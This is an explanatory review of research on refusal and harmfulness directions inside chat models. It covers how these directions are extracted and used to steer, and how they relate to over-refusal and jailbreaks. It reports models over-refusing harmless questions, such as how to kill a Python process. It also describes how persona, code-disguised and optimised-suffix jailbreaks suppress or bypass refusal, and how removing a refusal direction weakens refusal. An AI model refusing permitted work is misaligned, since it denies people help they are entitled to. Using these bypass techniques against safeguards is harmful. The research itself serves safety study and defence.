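# Aligning internal vectors for language model safety: methods, evaluation and limits

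## What are safety directions, and what does it mean to align them?

A safety direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal activations along which a safety-relevant property varies, such as how harmful a request is or how close the model is to refusing it. Researchers estimate these directions from sets of example prompts, then use them to read the model's state or change its behaviour. Aligning two of them means changing the model so that one follows the other, and in particular so that refusal follows the model's internal signal of harm.

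Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, but the trained models sometimes refuse ordinary requests and sometimes answer harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave a mild example, asking what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign and surrounding the question with innocent-looking instructions. They argue that training to follow instructions competes with training to refuse, and that the surrounding text leads the model to follow the instructions.

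Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, show a reply that declines to answer "How can I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a computer program. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had earlier put the same phrase beside "kill a person" in their test suite, *XSTest*, and concluded that such refusals come from oversensitivity to particular words.

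A model that refused everything would be harmless and useless, as Röttger and colleagues point out, so neither failure rate means much without the other. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared 24 models and found that safety and over-refusal were strongly correlated, so models that refused more harmful prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones too. This correlation is between separately trained models and doesn't show that the two failures must trade off inside any one of them, which can only be tested by looking at a model's internals.

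### Activations, projections and cosines

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it maintains a running vector, usually several thousand numbers long, which every layer reads from and adds to. This is the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, and describe a layer in two steps:

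$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention component (Attn) brings in information from the current and earlier tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into probabilities for the next token. Since every component adds to the same vector, a change at one layer carries through to later layers.

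Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions, and the model is more likely to refuse when an activation has a larger projection onto the vector $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. We compute the projection by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This gives $2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8$ for the activation $(4, 3)$ and $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$ for $(1, -1)$, so the model would be much closer to refusing in the first case.

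Cosine similarity divides the projection by the activation's length, so it measures only how closely the activation's direction matches $r$. The activation $(4, 3)$ has length 5 and a cosine of $0.96$ with $r$. Doubling it to $(8, 6)$ doubles the projection to 9.6 but does not change the cosine. The activation $(-4, 3)$ is orthogonal to $r$, so its projection and cosine are both zero. Researchers also use the cosine to compare two directions. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to orthogonal, so even a cosine of 0.5 suggests substantial overlap.

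### Two ways to extract a direction

The most common recipe is the difference of means. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each set, and subtracted:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

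Here $t$ runs over the prompts in each set $D$. Suppose two harmful prompts in the two-dimensional model give the activations $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 2)$, and two harmless prompts give $(0, 0)$ and $(2, -2)$. The harmful mean is $(4, 3)$ and the harmless mean is $(1, -1)$. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ from before.

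The alternative is to train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups of points. The direction is the boundary's normal vector, the one perpendicular to it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VA*, train two of these at each layer, one to separate harmless from harmful inputs and one to separate answered from refused inputs. Each SVM solves

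$$\min_{w,\,\zeta}\; \|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \zeta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot o_i) \ge 1 - \zeta_i, \quad \zeta_i \ge 0$$

where $o_i$ is the layer's output for input $i$, the label $y_i$ is $+1$ for harmless or answered inputs and $-1$ for harmful or refused ones, $\zeta_i$ measures how far a point falls on the wrong side of its margin, and $C$ sets the penalty for that. Scaling $w$ to length 1 gives the direction. Because of the choice of labels, the resulting "benign vector" and "answer vector" point roughly opposite to a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. The formula has no offset term, since Zhang and colleagues found that the boundaries in their models pass through the origin.

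They prefer SVMs because the points nearest the boundary largely determine the normal vector, whereas every point affects a mean. On the four toy activations above, an ordinary SVM (with an offset) gives the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$, about 8 degrees from the difference of means. Adding a third harmful prompt far from the rest, at $(13, 3)$, moves the harmful mean to $(7, 3)$ and rotates the difference of means by 19 degrees, to about $(0.83, 0.55)$. The SVM direction doesn't change, because the new point lies well beyond the margin. However, the SVM direction depends on borderline prompts, which are also the most likely to have doubtful labels.

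### Choosing a layer and a token position

Either recipe gives a different direction at every layer and token position, and most of them are of little use. Arditi and colleagues looked only at the template tokens that chat software inserts between the user's instruction and the model's reply, where the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer. They tested every candidate on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and kept the one with the strongest control over refusal, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless prompts. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only promote the word "I" at the start of "I cannot". In nine of their thirteen models the chosen direction came from the last template token, but its layer ranged from about a quarter to just over three quarters of the way through the model.

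To detect refusal during this search they used the probability of typical opening tokens. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, object that this misfires, since a reply that begins with "I" may go on "can do that!", and they offer an automated selector that never reads the output. Its candidates are the difference-of-means vectors at the last five template tokens of every layer. The selector works as follows:

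1. It finds the 10% of layers at which the activations for harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity, on the assumption that refusal shows most clearly there.
2. It adds a candidate to the activations of harmless prompts and measures, at those layers, how closely the result resembles the activations of harmful prompts.
3. It makes the corresponding comparison in the other direction, adds the two cosines, and picks the candidate with the highest total, leaving out late layers and candidates that disturb the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

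Across eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the selector was generally competitive with the search based on output words, though occasionally worse. It has an advantage when outputs carry no information. Siu and colleagues used a system prompt to make models refuse everything during selection, and the selector still found working directions. When they applied the same prompt during extraction as well, several models did much worse, because a better selector can't make up for candidates that come from a poor contrast between the two sets of prompts. For Qwen2.5-72B, the share of harmless prompts on which the chosen direction induced refusal (tested without the system prompt) fell from 63% to 1%.

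### The refusal direction

The refusal direction comes from Arditi and colleagues, who tested thirteen open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the single best vector and added it to the activations at the layer it came from, at all token positions. They then gave the models 100 harmless instructions that chat models normally answer, and the models refused them. Gemma 7B, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. In the toy model, this corresponds to adding the difference of means, which moves the average harmless activation from $(1, -1)$ to the average harmful one at $(4, 3)$. Removing the direction weakens the refusal of harmful requests.

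The "refusal direction" is named for what it does. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that its meaning remains unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. This is plausible because they extracted it by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. They also describe their work as an existence proof, not a study of the best way to find such a direction.

Later work also found that directions can control refusal, but it identified more than one. According to the review of earlier research in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted eleven directions from different kinds of refusal, including safety refusals, refusals of incomplete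 questions and refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlap but are not the same. Adding more of a direction also does not always increase refusal. Siu and colleagues found that, in models with weakened safety training, adding two or three times the vector sometimes left a model less safe than adding it once.

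### Three uses of a direction

The simplest use of a direction is to change its strength for every prompt. If $x$ is an activation and $r$ is a refusal direction of length 1, the new activation $x' = x + \alpha r$ has a projection onto $r$ that is higher by exactly $\alpha$, or lower if $\alpha$ is negative. Changing activations this way during generation, without changing the weights, is called steering.

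The table below shows how uniform steering affects the four combinations of request and response. Each row is one prompt to a toy model that refuses whenever the projection onto $r$ exceeds 2.5.

| Request | Response | Outcome | Projection | After adding 1.2 | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Answered | Failure (a jailbreak has worked) | 1.5 | 2.7, refused | 0.5, answered |
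| Harmful | Refused | Correct | 3.0 | 4.2, refused | 2.0, answered |
| Harmless | Answered | Correct | 1.8 | 3.0, refused | 0.8, answered |
| Harmless | Refused | Failure (over-refusal) | 3.2 | 4.4, refused | 2.2, answered |

Adding 1.2 to every projection stops the jailbreak but creates a new over-refusal. Subtracting 1 fixes the original over-refusal but makes the model comply with a harmful request it used to refuse. Either way, two of the four responses are correct, the same number as before. Adding the same amount to every projection leaves their order unchanged, so this kind of steering is equivalent to moving the threshold. If all harmful prompts projected higher than all harmless ones, a misplaced threshold would cause only one of the two failures, and a uniform shift could remove it without creating the other. When both failures occur at the same threshold, as in the table, some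 harmless prompt projects higher than some harmful one, and no uniform shift can correct the responses to both.

Joad and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their test set held 200 prompts, 50 for each row of the table, so every unsteered model began with 50% correct by construction. When they steered towards refusal along each of the eleven directions, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, while refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts usually rose together to 90% or more. These figures come from strong steering, and a model that refuses everything scores exactly 50% on such a set, which partly explains the result. The two refusal rates also rose in parallel as the strength increased from weak settings, which is stronger evidence. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals. Joad and colleagues make no claim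 about much larger models, and whether the same holds for them is an open question.

Zhang and colleagues offer a stronger explanation of the trade-off than their evidence supports. They find that the answer vector and the benign vector are nearly orthogonal in their models, and infer that the projection onto the answer vector carries no information about whether an input is harmful. But two orthogonal directions can both carry that information. If harmful activations gather around $(1, 1)$ and harmless ones around $(-1, -1)$, either coordinate alone tells the groups apart. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most ordinary ones, so the two signals must be correlated on easy prompts. The trade-off requires only some overlap on the hard ones.

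A method can also change the strength only for some prompts. The formula becomes $x' = x + \alpha\, g(x)\, r$, where $g(x)$ is close to 1 for prompts that a detector marks as harmful and close to 0 for the rest. In the table, a good detector would add 1.2 to the first row and leave the third at 1.8, which would stop the jailbreak without side effects. The over-refusal in the last row would remain unless the method also subtracted something from prompts that the detector marks as harmless. The results now depend on the detector's accuracy, and the detector has to run alongside the model each time it generates text.

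The remaining use of safety directions is to tie one to another, which is vector alignment in the strict sense. This changes the model itself so that refusal rises and falls with its harm signal, without an outside rule for when to steer. Zhang and colleagues edit the weights so that the projection onto the answer vector matches a rescaled projection onto the benign vector. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model until its harmfulness and refusal directions are both active on harmful prompts and both inactive on harmless ones. In principle, tying the directions together can correct both the first and last rows of the table, since refusal would rise on harmful requests and fall on harmless ones. This works only where the harm signal is right. A jailbreak that suppresses the signal by disguising a request would also suppress refusal, and the model would still refuse a harmless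 question that it registers as dangerous.

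## Do models represent harm and refusal separately?

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. If a model used one signal for both, its refusals would already follow its judgment of harm, and there would be no separate vectors to align. Experiments on open models, mostly with 14 billion parameters or fewer, suggest that models have separate but connected signals. A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, but strengthening the harm signal makes refusal more likely.

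### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two token positions in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last template token, immediately before the reply. The model has processed the whole request by either position, but the template tokens affect refusal. Leaving them out reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

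Harm and refusal mostly go together on ordinary prompts, which therefore can't reveal which property a position tracks. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the failures. At each layer they averaged the activations of refused harmful instructions and of answered harmless ones, which gave two centres, $\mu_{\text{RH}}$ and $\mu_{\text{AH}}$. They then scored the activation $h$ of any other instruction by

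$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{AH}})$$

A positive score means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful instructions. The two kinds of failure swapped sides between the two positions:

| Instruction | At the last instruction token | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

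Activations group by content at the last instruction token and by the model's subsequent behaviour at the template token. The grouping by content appeared across the layers in all three models, but in Llama-2 the grouping by behaviour emerged only in the later layers. The researchers also tested the tokens around and between these two. Activations for both kinds of failure grouped by harm in every model only at the last instruction token.

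These averages hide a good deal of variation. Zhao and colleagues also used the score at the instruction token, averaged over layers, to classify instructions as harmful when the result was positive. Among harmless instructions that the models had refused, this detector correctly labelled 100% for Llama-2, 79% for Llama-3 and 92% for Qwen2. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the harmless centre included other prompts from XSTest, the suite that supplied the refused ones. Among harmful instructions that the models had answered, it correctly labelled 94% for Llama-2 but only 59% for Llama-3 and 55% for Qwen2. The signal was therefore usually correct when the two newer models over-refused, but it missed more than 40% of the harmful requests they answered. Making the models refuse whenever the score is positive would not prevent those answers.

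### The reply inversion task

To test whether the two signals have different effects, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the centres at the instruction token, and a refusal direction as the same kind of difference at the last template token. In Llama-2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless instructions could make a model refuse. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of harmless instructions at its best layer (the ninth), and the refusal direction made it refuse 100% at its best layer (the eleventh). The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama-2 and Qwen2.

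A model may refuse because it now treats the request as harmful or because something has pushed it directly into refusing, so refusals alone can't separate the two. To distinguish them, the researchers added a question after the instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. Pushing the model towards refusal should therefore leave the "No" in place, whereas pushing it to treat the instruction as harmful should change the answer to "Certainly".

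In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results were similar with other wordings of the question and in Llama-3. Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless instructions tended to make the model say "Certainly", although the instructions were no more harmful than before. This fits the researchers' view that the refusal direction mainly affects the form of the reply.

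The experiment added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so the experiment added it to every input token instead. Some of the contrast between their effects could therefore come from where each direction was added. The harmfulness direction still changes the answer at a position where the refusal direction does almost nothing, which supports two distinct directions but is weaker evidence than opposite effects would be.

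### Four directions, in the prompt and in the reply

Both of these positions come before the model has written anything. Chua and colleagues added a second pair of directions, taken from the reply. For the prompt they followed the same recipe, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. For the reply they averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of text: benign answers ($\bar h_B$), harmful answers ($\bar h_H$), which they obtained by removing the refusal direction, and refusals ($\bar h_R$). The two new directions, each scaled to length 1, are

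$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_H - \bar h_B, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_R - \bar h_H$$

The refusals and the harmful answers respond to the same prompts, so the second subtraction cancels much of what comes from the topic.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the prompt's harmfulness and refusal directions peaks around layer 12 of 32 and is lowest in layers 20 to 28. At layer 12, all four directions overlap. By layer 27, the two harmfulness directions are still similar to each other, as are the two refusal directions, but the harmfulness directions are nearly orthogonal to the refusal directions. Qwen2.5-7B has no comparable peak, and the cosine similarity between its prompt directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network.

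This difference between model families may help explain the steering results. The layers where the harmfulness direction worked best in Llama-3 are near those where Chua and colleagues find harm and refusal closest in Llama-3.1. In Qwen, where the directions are far apart throughout, steering along the harmfulness direction produced fewer refusals. The two studies used different versions of both models, so this explanation is tentative.

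The cosine between the reply directions needs a different baseline, because $\bar h_H$ enters one difference with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine would be $-0.5$. In Llama it is 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27. In Qwen it rises from 0.42 to 0.69. A positive value means that harmful answers lie partly between benign answers and refusals, so moving from benign to harmful also moves partway towards refusal. A cosine of 0.69, or 46 degrees, is substantial overlap, and Chua and colleagues describe Qwen's reply directions as closer to a single axis.

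They report that the four-direction structure also appears in Mistral-7B, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B. In all five families, the harm directions from the prompt and the reply are positively aligned with each other, as are the two refusal directions, but the separation between harm and refusal in the prompt varies. They list Qwen among the models whose prompt directions are more entangled, which is hard to reconcile with their own reported cosines of 0.05 to 0.17.

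### What happens to the signals during a jailbreak

The two directions can be used to test whether an attack hides the harm or leaves it visible and stops the refusal. Zhao and colleagues found examples of both. When an attack added an optimised string of characters to the end of the request, their detector labelled 91% to 100% of the successful jailbreaks as harmful, depending on the model. For persuasive rewrites, the figure was 42% to 75%. For prompt templates that wrap the request in a fictional role, it was 100% in both Llama models and 54% in Qwen2.

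Chua and colleagues projected prompts from three types of attack onto the harmfulness and refusal directions at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. Persona prompts activated the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction. Requests disguised as code activated neither and looked much like benign prompts. Automated rewrites had lower projections on the harmfulness direction than benign prompts did, but they activated the refusal direction. The model answered these rewrites anyway, so activating the refusal direction at layer 27 is not enough to produce a refusal.

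Once the model began to write, however, its harmful answers to persona prompts and to rewrites projected strongly onto both reply directions, about as strongly as ordinary harmful answers. Answers to code-disguised requests had a weaker harm signal but were still distinguishable from benign ones. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model represents content as harmful while generating it, even when it had not represented the request that way, and that the refusal signal arrives too late for the model to switch to a refusal.

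"Recognises" may be too strong a word. A model processes its own output as it writes, so its activations will contain information about any harmful text it has already written. The reply directions capture this contrast between harmful and benign text, but a strong projection doesn't show that the model uses the information. The researchers also measured each group at the token where its signal peaked, so their results show the strongest signal rather than the typical one. The presence of this information is still enough for someone designing a defence, because training might connect it to refusal.

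### What a right angle can show

Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between the answer vector and the benign vector in twelve models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and found that it was about 90 degrees at every layer. They infer that the decision to answer and the judgement of safety are independent processes in models. One of the twelve was Llama-3.1-8B, for which Chua and colleagues report an overlap at mid-depth. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of this overlap, but the two studies measured different things.

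| | Zhao and colleagues | Chua and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Residual stream | Residual stream | Output of one attention or MLP component |
| Recipe | Difference of means | Difference of means | Support vector machine |
| Main contrast between the two directions | Token position | Token position | Labels: harmful or harmless, answered or refused |
| Harmful prompts | AdvBench, JailbreakBench | AdvBench | S-Eval |
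| Harmless prompts | Alpaca, XSTest | UltraChat | ORFuzzSet |
| Result | Cosine about 0.1 in Llama-2 | Llama-3.1: close near layer 12, apart in layers 20 to 28 | About 90 degrees in all twelve models |

The residual stream is a running total of what every earlier layer has added, whereas a component's output is only what that component adds. Two directions can overlap in the total even if they are perpendicular in each component's output, so the two results for Llama-3.1-8B could both be correct.

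The choice of prompts also affects whether harm and refusal appear separate. AdvBench contains blunt harmful requests and UltraChat contains ordinary conversation, so models refuse nearly every harmful prompt and answer nearly every harmless one. Labelling these prompts by harm or by refusal would therefore give almost the same labels and almost the same direction. The two labels differ more often on ORFuzzSet, a collection for testing over-refusal. On test prompts that Zhang and colleagues selected for difficulty, Mistral-7B answered 81% of the harmful ones and refused 29% of the harmless ones, so it refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. Labels like these will tend to give different directions, which helps researchers distinguish the two signals but reveals little about how they relate on everyday prompts.

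Two unrelated vectors would be expected to be about 90 degrees apart. The cosine between random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about $1/64$, or 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs are between 88 and 92 degrees apart. Llama-2 has the same number of dimensions, so its cosine of 0.1 is small but well above chance, even though the corresponding angle of 84 degrees could look like a right angle on a plot.

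Nor do perpendicular directions imply unrelated projections. If $a$ and $b$ are two directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations across prompts, the covariance of the projections is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(a \cdot x,\; b \cdot x) = a^{\top} \Sigma\, b$$

This reduces to a multiple of $a \cdot b$ only when activations have the same variance in every direction, and there is no reason to expect that in a language model.

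Projections onto two directions at right angles can be correlated or uncorrelated, depending on the prompts. Let $a = (1, 0)$ be a refusal direction and $b = (0, 1)$ a harmfulness direction, and suppose four prompts have activations $(2, 1)$, $(1, 2)$, $(-1, -2)$ and $(-2, -1)$. The projections onto $a$ are 2, 1, −1 and −2, and those onto $b$ are 1, 2, −2 and −1. Their pairwise products add up to 8 and the squares in each list add up to 10, so the correlation is $8/10 = 0.8$. With the same directions but four other prompts, at $(2, 1)$, $(-1, 2)$, $(-2, -1)$ and $(1, -2)$, the products are 2, −2, 2 and −2, so the correlation is zero.

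Directions that are not orthogonal can also have uncorrelated projections. On the first four prompts, projections onto the direction $(4, -5)/\sqrt{41}$ are uncorrelated with projections onto $a$, and the two directions are 51 degrees apart.

Zhang and colleagues anticipate the point about random vectors. They reply that their vectors carry real content, since one separates benign from toxic inputs with high accuracy and the other separates answered from refused inputs. If that accuracy holds on new prompts, the vectors aren't just noise. The test needs new prompts because, with thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of the 256 prompts in their analysis. But even high accuracy on new prompts wouldn't support their further claim that the projection onto the answer vector carries no information about harm. Suppose this projection predicts refusal correctly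 on 95% of prompts, and refusal matches harm on 90% of them. The projection can then be wrong about harm on at most $5\% + 10\% = 15\%$ of prompts, so it predicts harm correctly on at least 85%.

Their accuracy results contain a better argument for two signals, which doesn't depend on angles. If harm and refusal labels agree on only half of a set of prompts, a single projection with a single threshold can at best get both labels right on that half, and it will get exactly one right on the other half. Its two accuracies therefore average at most 75%. If separate directions average clearly more than 75% on new prompts, the model must carry more than one relevant signal.

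The harm and refusal signals can be distinct without being independent. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse 94% of harmless instructions, so in that model at least, the harm signal contributes to refusal. Two directions can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and still interact, because later layers can use one to change the other.

### More than one direction for each concept

One direction each for harm and refusal may be too few. Zhao and colleagues extracted harmfulness directions for different categories of risk in Qwen2. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for the other categories. For refusal directions, the figure was 0.89. In the reply inversion task, subtracting the hate, harassment and violence direction made the model answer "No" on 100% of the harmful prompts in that category. The direction for adult content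 worked equally well, but the one for political campaigning had this effect on only 32%, and the average over all categories reached 52%.

Their detector has the same weakness. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version flagged only 20% to 51% of unsafe texts, depending on the category. After they added a small number of examples from each category to the harmful centre (50 for sexual content), it flagged between 83% and 95%. The scores cover only unsafe texts, so part of the gain could come from the detector flagging more texts overall, including safe ones. Even so, a "harmfulness direction" clearly depends on which harms are in the examples used to build it.

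Refusal directions look uniform in that comparison because all of them concern safety. Joad and colleagues included other reasons for not complying, and the cosines between their eleven directions in Gemma-2-9B range from −0.06 (incomplete requests and over-refusals) to 0.92 (hate speech and assistance with crimes). Some of this spread seems to come from how each dataset was written. The safety directions from two datasets have a cosine of 0.66, which is lower than the 0.72 between one of them and a direction from its own dataset for questions with no determinate answer.

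In Gemma, strong steering along any of the eleven directions led to refusal of at least 98% of harmful prompts, though the wording of the refusals varied. The effects of removing a direction varied much more. Joad and colleagues removed a direction $r$ by subtracting an activation's projection onto it, $x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$. The unsteered model refused half of the harmful prompts in their test set. In Gemma, removing the direction for hate speech or for assistance with crimes lowered the refusal rate to zero, while removing the direction for incomplete requests left it at 34%, and for unsupported requests at 45%. So several directions can induce refusal, but the model relies on only some of them to refuse harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate stayed between 35% and 64% whichever direction they removed, and they suggest that this model has redundant routes to refusal.

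To explain why steering along such different directions raises refusal rates so similarly, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few active components, called latents, drawn from a large dictionary. They ranked latents by how much more often each fires on prompts that call for refusal, and kept the top 1,000 of 16,384 for each of the eleven kinds. All eleven lists shared 591 latents at layer 9 and 421 at layer 31. Directions rebuilt from refusal latents had average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. On this account, the eleven directions are different mixtures of shared latents, plus rarer ones that affect style. The rebuilt directions are stronger evidence for this than the overlap between lists, because lists of 1,000 would overlap heavily anyway if only a couple of thousand latents ever fire at the token in question.

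### Does strength along a direction have a fixed meaning?

All of this work assumes some version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, disputes two of the hypothesis's claims: that a larger amount of a direction means more of the same concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts.

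He used gradient descent to learn a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. He also learned two vectors that steer towards different tasks, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

A small example shows how a network can do this. Let $p$ be the projection onto some direction, and let $[z]_+$ equal $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, which is a standard operation inside neural networks. The quantity

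$$[p]_+ - 2\,[p-1]_+ + [p-2]_+$$

equals 1 at $p = 1$ and falls back to 0 for every $p$ of 2 or more. Shifting it by 2 gives a quantity that is 1 at $p = 3$ and 0 at $p = 1$. If the first triggers one behaviour and the second another, a strength of 1 produces only the first and a strength of 3 only the second.

Hewitt shows that a direction can behave this way, but not that the refusal direction does. He searched for vectors with this property, whereas safety directions come from averages over real prompts. He answers this objection by arguing that averages of high-dimensional activations are odd too, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely. He also argues that vectors learned by gradient descent steer better than differences of means, though he accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Evidence about refusal is mixed, because stronger steering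 usually brought more refusal, but not always in the models with weakened safety training that Siu and colleagues tested.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* also questions whether steering vectors represent the concepts they are meant to steer. It used a sparse autoencoder to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and checked whether they contained the corresponding latents. The right latent was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. Joad and colleagues found a close match, but their test was easier because they began with latents chosen for firing on refusals. Shukla's result could also reflect poor labels for the latents.

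These results weaken claims about what a direction means much more than claims about observed behaviour. A vector that makes a model refuse need not be the model's own representation of refusal, or the only one, and a projection twice as large need not indicate a request twice as harmful. But whatever the correct theory of representation, adding the refusal direction did make models refuse, and activations at the instruction token did predict harm in the settings where researchers tested them.

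Vector alignment depends on both kinds of claim. The weight edit in LLM-VA ties the two projections together for both weak and strong signals. It therefore relies on strength along each vector having a consistent meaning across that range. If the meaning varies, the edit could match the projections exactly and the model could still give the wrong replies to some prompts.

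## How do steering methods choose which prompts to push towards refusal?

Applying the same push to every prompt, $x' = x + \alpha r$, makes a model refuse harmless prompts too. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), a small Qwen model steered this way was asked to name two countries that use the euro and replied that it was not able to provide the information.

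Later methods make the push depend on the prompt. In the notation $x' = x + \alpha\,g(x)\,r$, they differ mainly in how they compute $g(x)$, which can be an on/off switch, a signed or graded strength, or the output of a trained function. Some also change the direction of the push, and one of the newest does not use a refusal direction.

### CAST: switching the push on and off

Conditional activation steering (CAST), the method that Lee and colleagues propose, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector $v$ is a refusal direction, and the condition vector $c$ serves only to detect harmful prompts. To extract both, the researchers centre the activations of two contrasting sets and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a group of points varies most. The procedure has four steps:

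1. For the behaviour vector, they combine 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant reply. This gives 10,000 contrasting pairs, and they average the activations over the opening words.
2. For the condition vector, they pair 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts from 45 categories with random harmless instructions, and average the activations over every token of each prompt.
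3. A grid search picks the layer and threshold $\theta$ that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, and decides whether the switch should turn on above the threshold or below it.
4. At run time, the method compares the prompt's activation with its own projection onto $c$. If the similarity passes the threshold, it adds $\alpha v$ at the chosen layers for the rest of the reply. Otherwise it leaves the model alone.

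Written as a formula, with $f$ equal to 1 when its input passes the threshold and 0 when it does not, the rule is

$$x' = x + f\big(\cos(x,\ \mathrm{proj}_c\,x)\big)\,\alpha v, \qquad \mathrm{proj}_c\,x = \frac{x \cdot c}{c \cdot c}\,c$$

With this rule, the small Qwen model refused to write a story romanticising suicide and answered the question about the euro, although the first country it named was the European Union, which is not a country.

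Because the projection of $x$ onto $c$ always lies on the same side as $x$, the cosine in this formula equals $|\cos(x, c)|$. An activation pointing directly away from $c$ therefore gets the same score as one pointing along it. This symmetry suits PCA, which finds a line but doesn't determine which end of it corresponds to harm. In practice, Lee and colleagues apply a tanh function to the projection, which preserves the symmetry.

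A switch is useful partly because developers can write rules with it. They can extract separate condition vectors for adult content and social stereotypes and have the model refuse any prompt that matches either. They can also reverse the comparison so that a legal assistant refuses everything except legal questions.

Lee and colleagues write that generated text could also trigger the switch. However, *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST as a baseline, runs the check only while the model processes the prompt and describes this as consistent with the original implementation. A prompt-only check will miss the code-disguised requests that Chua and colleagues studied, because they looked benign in the prompt and produced a harm signal only in the reply.

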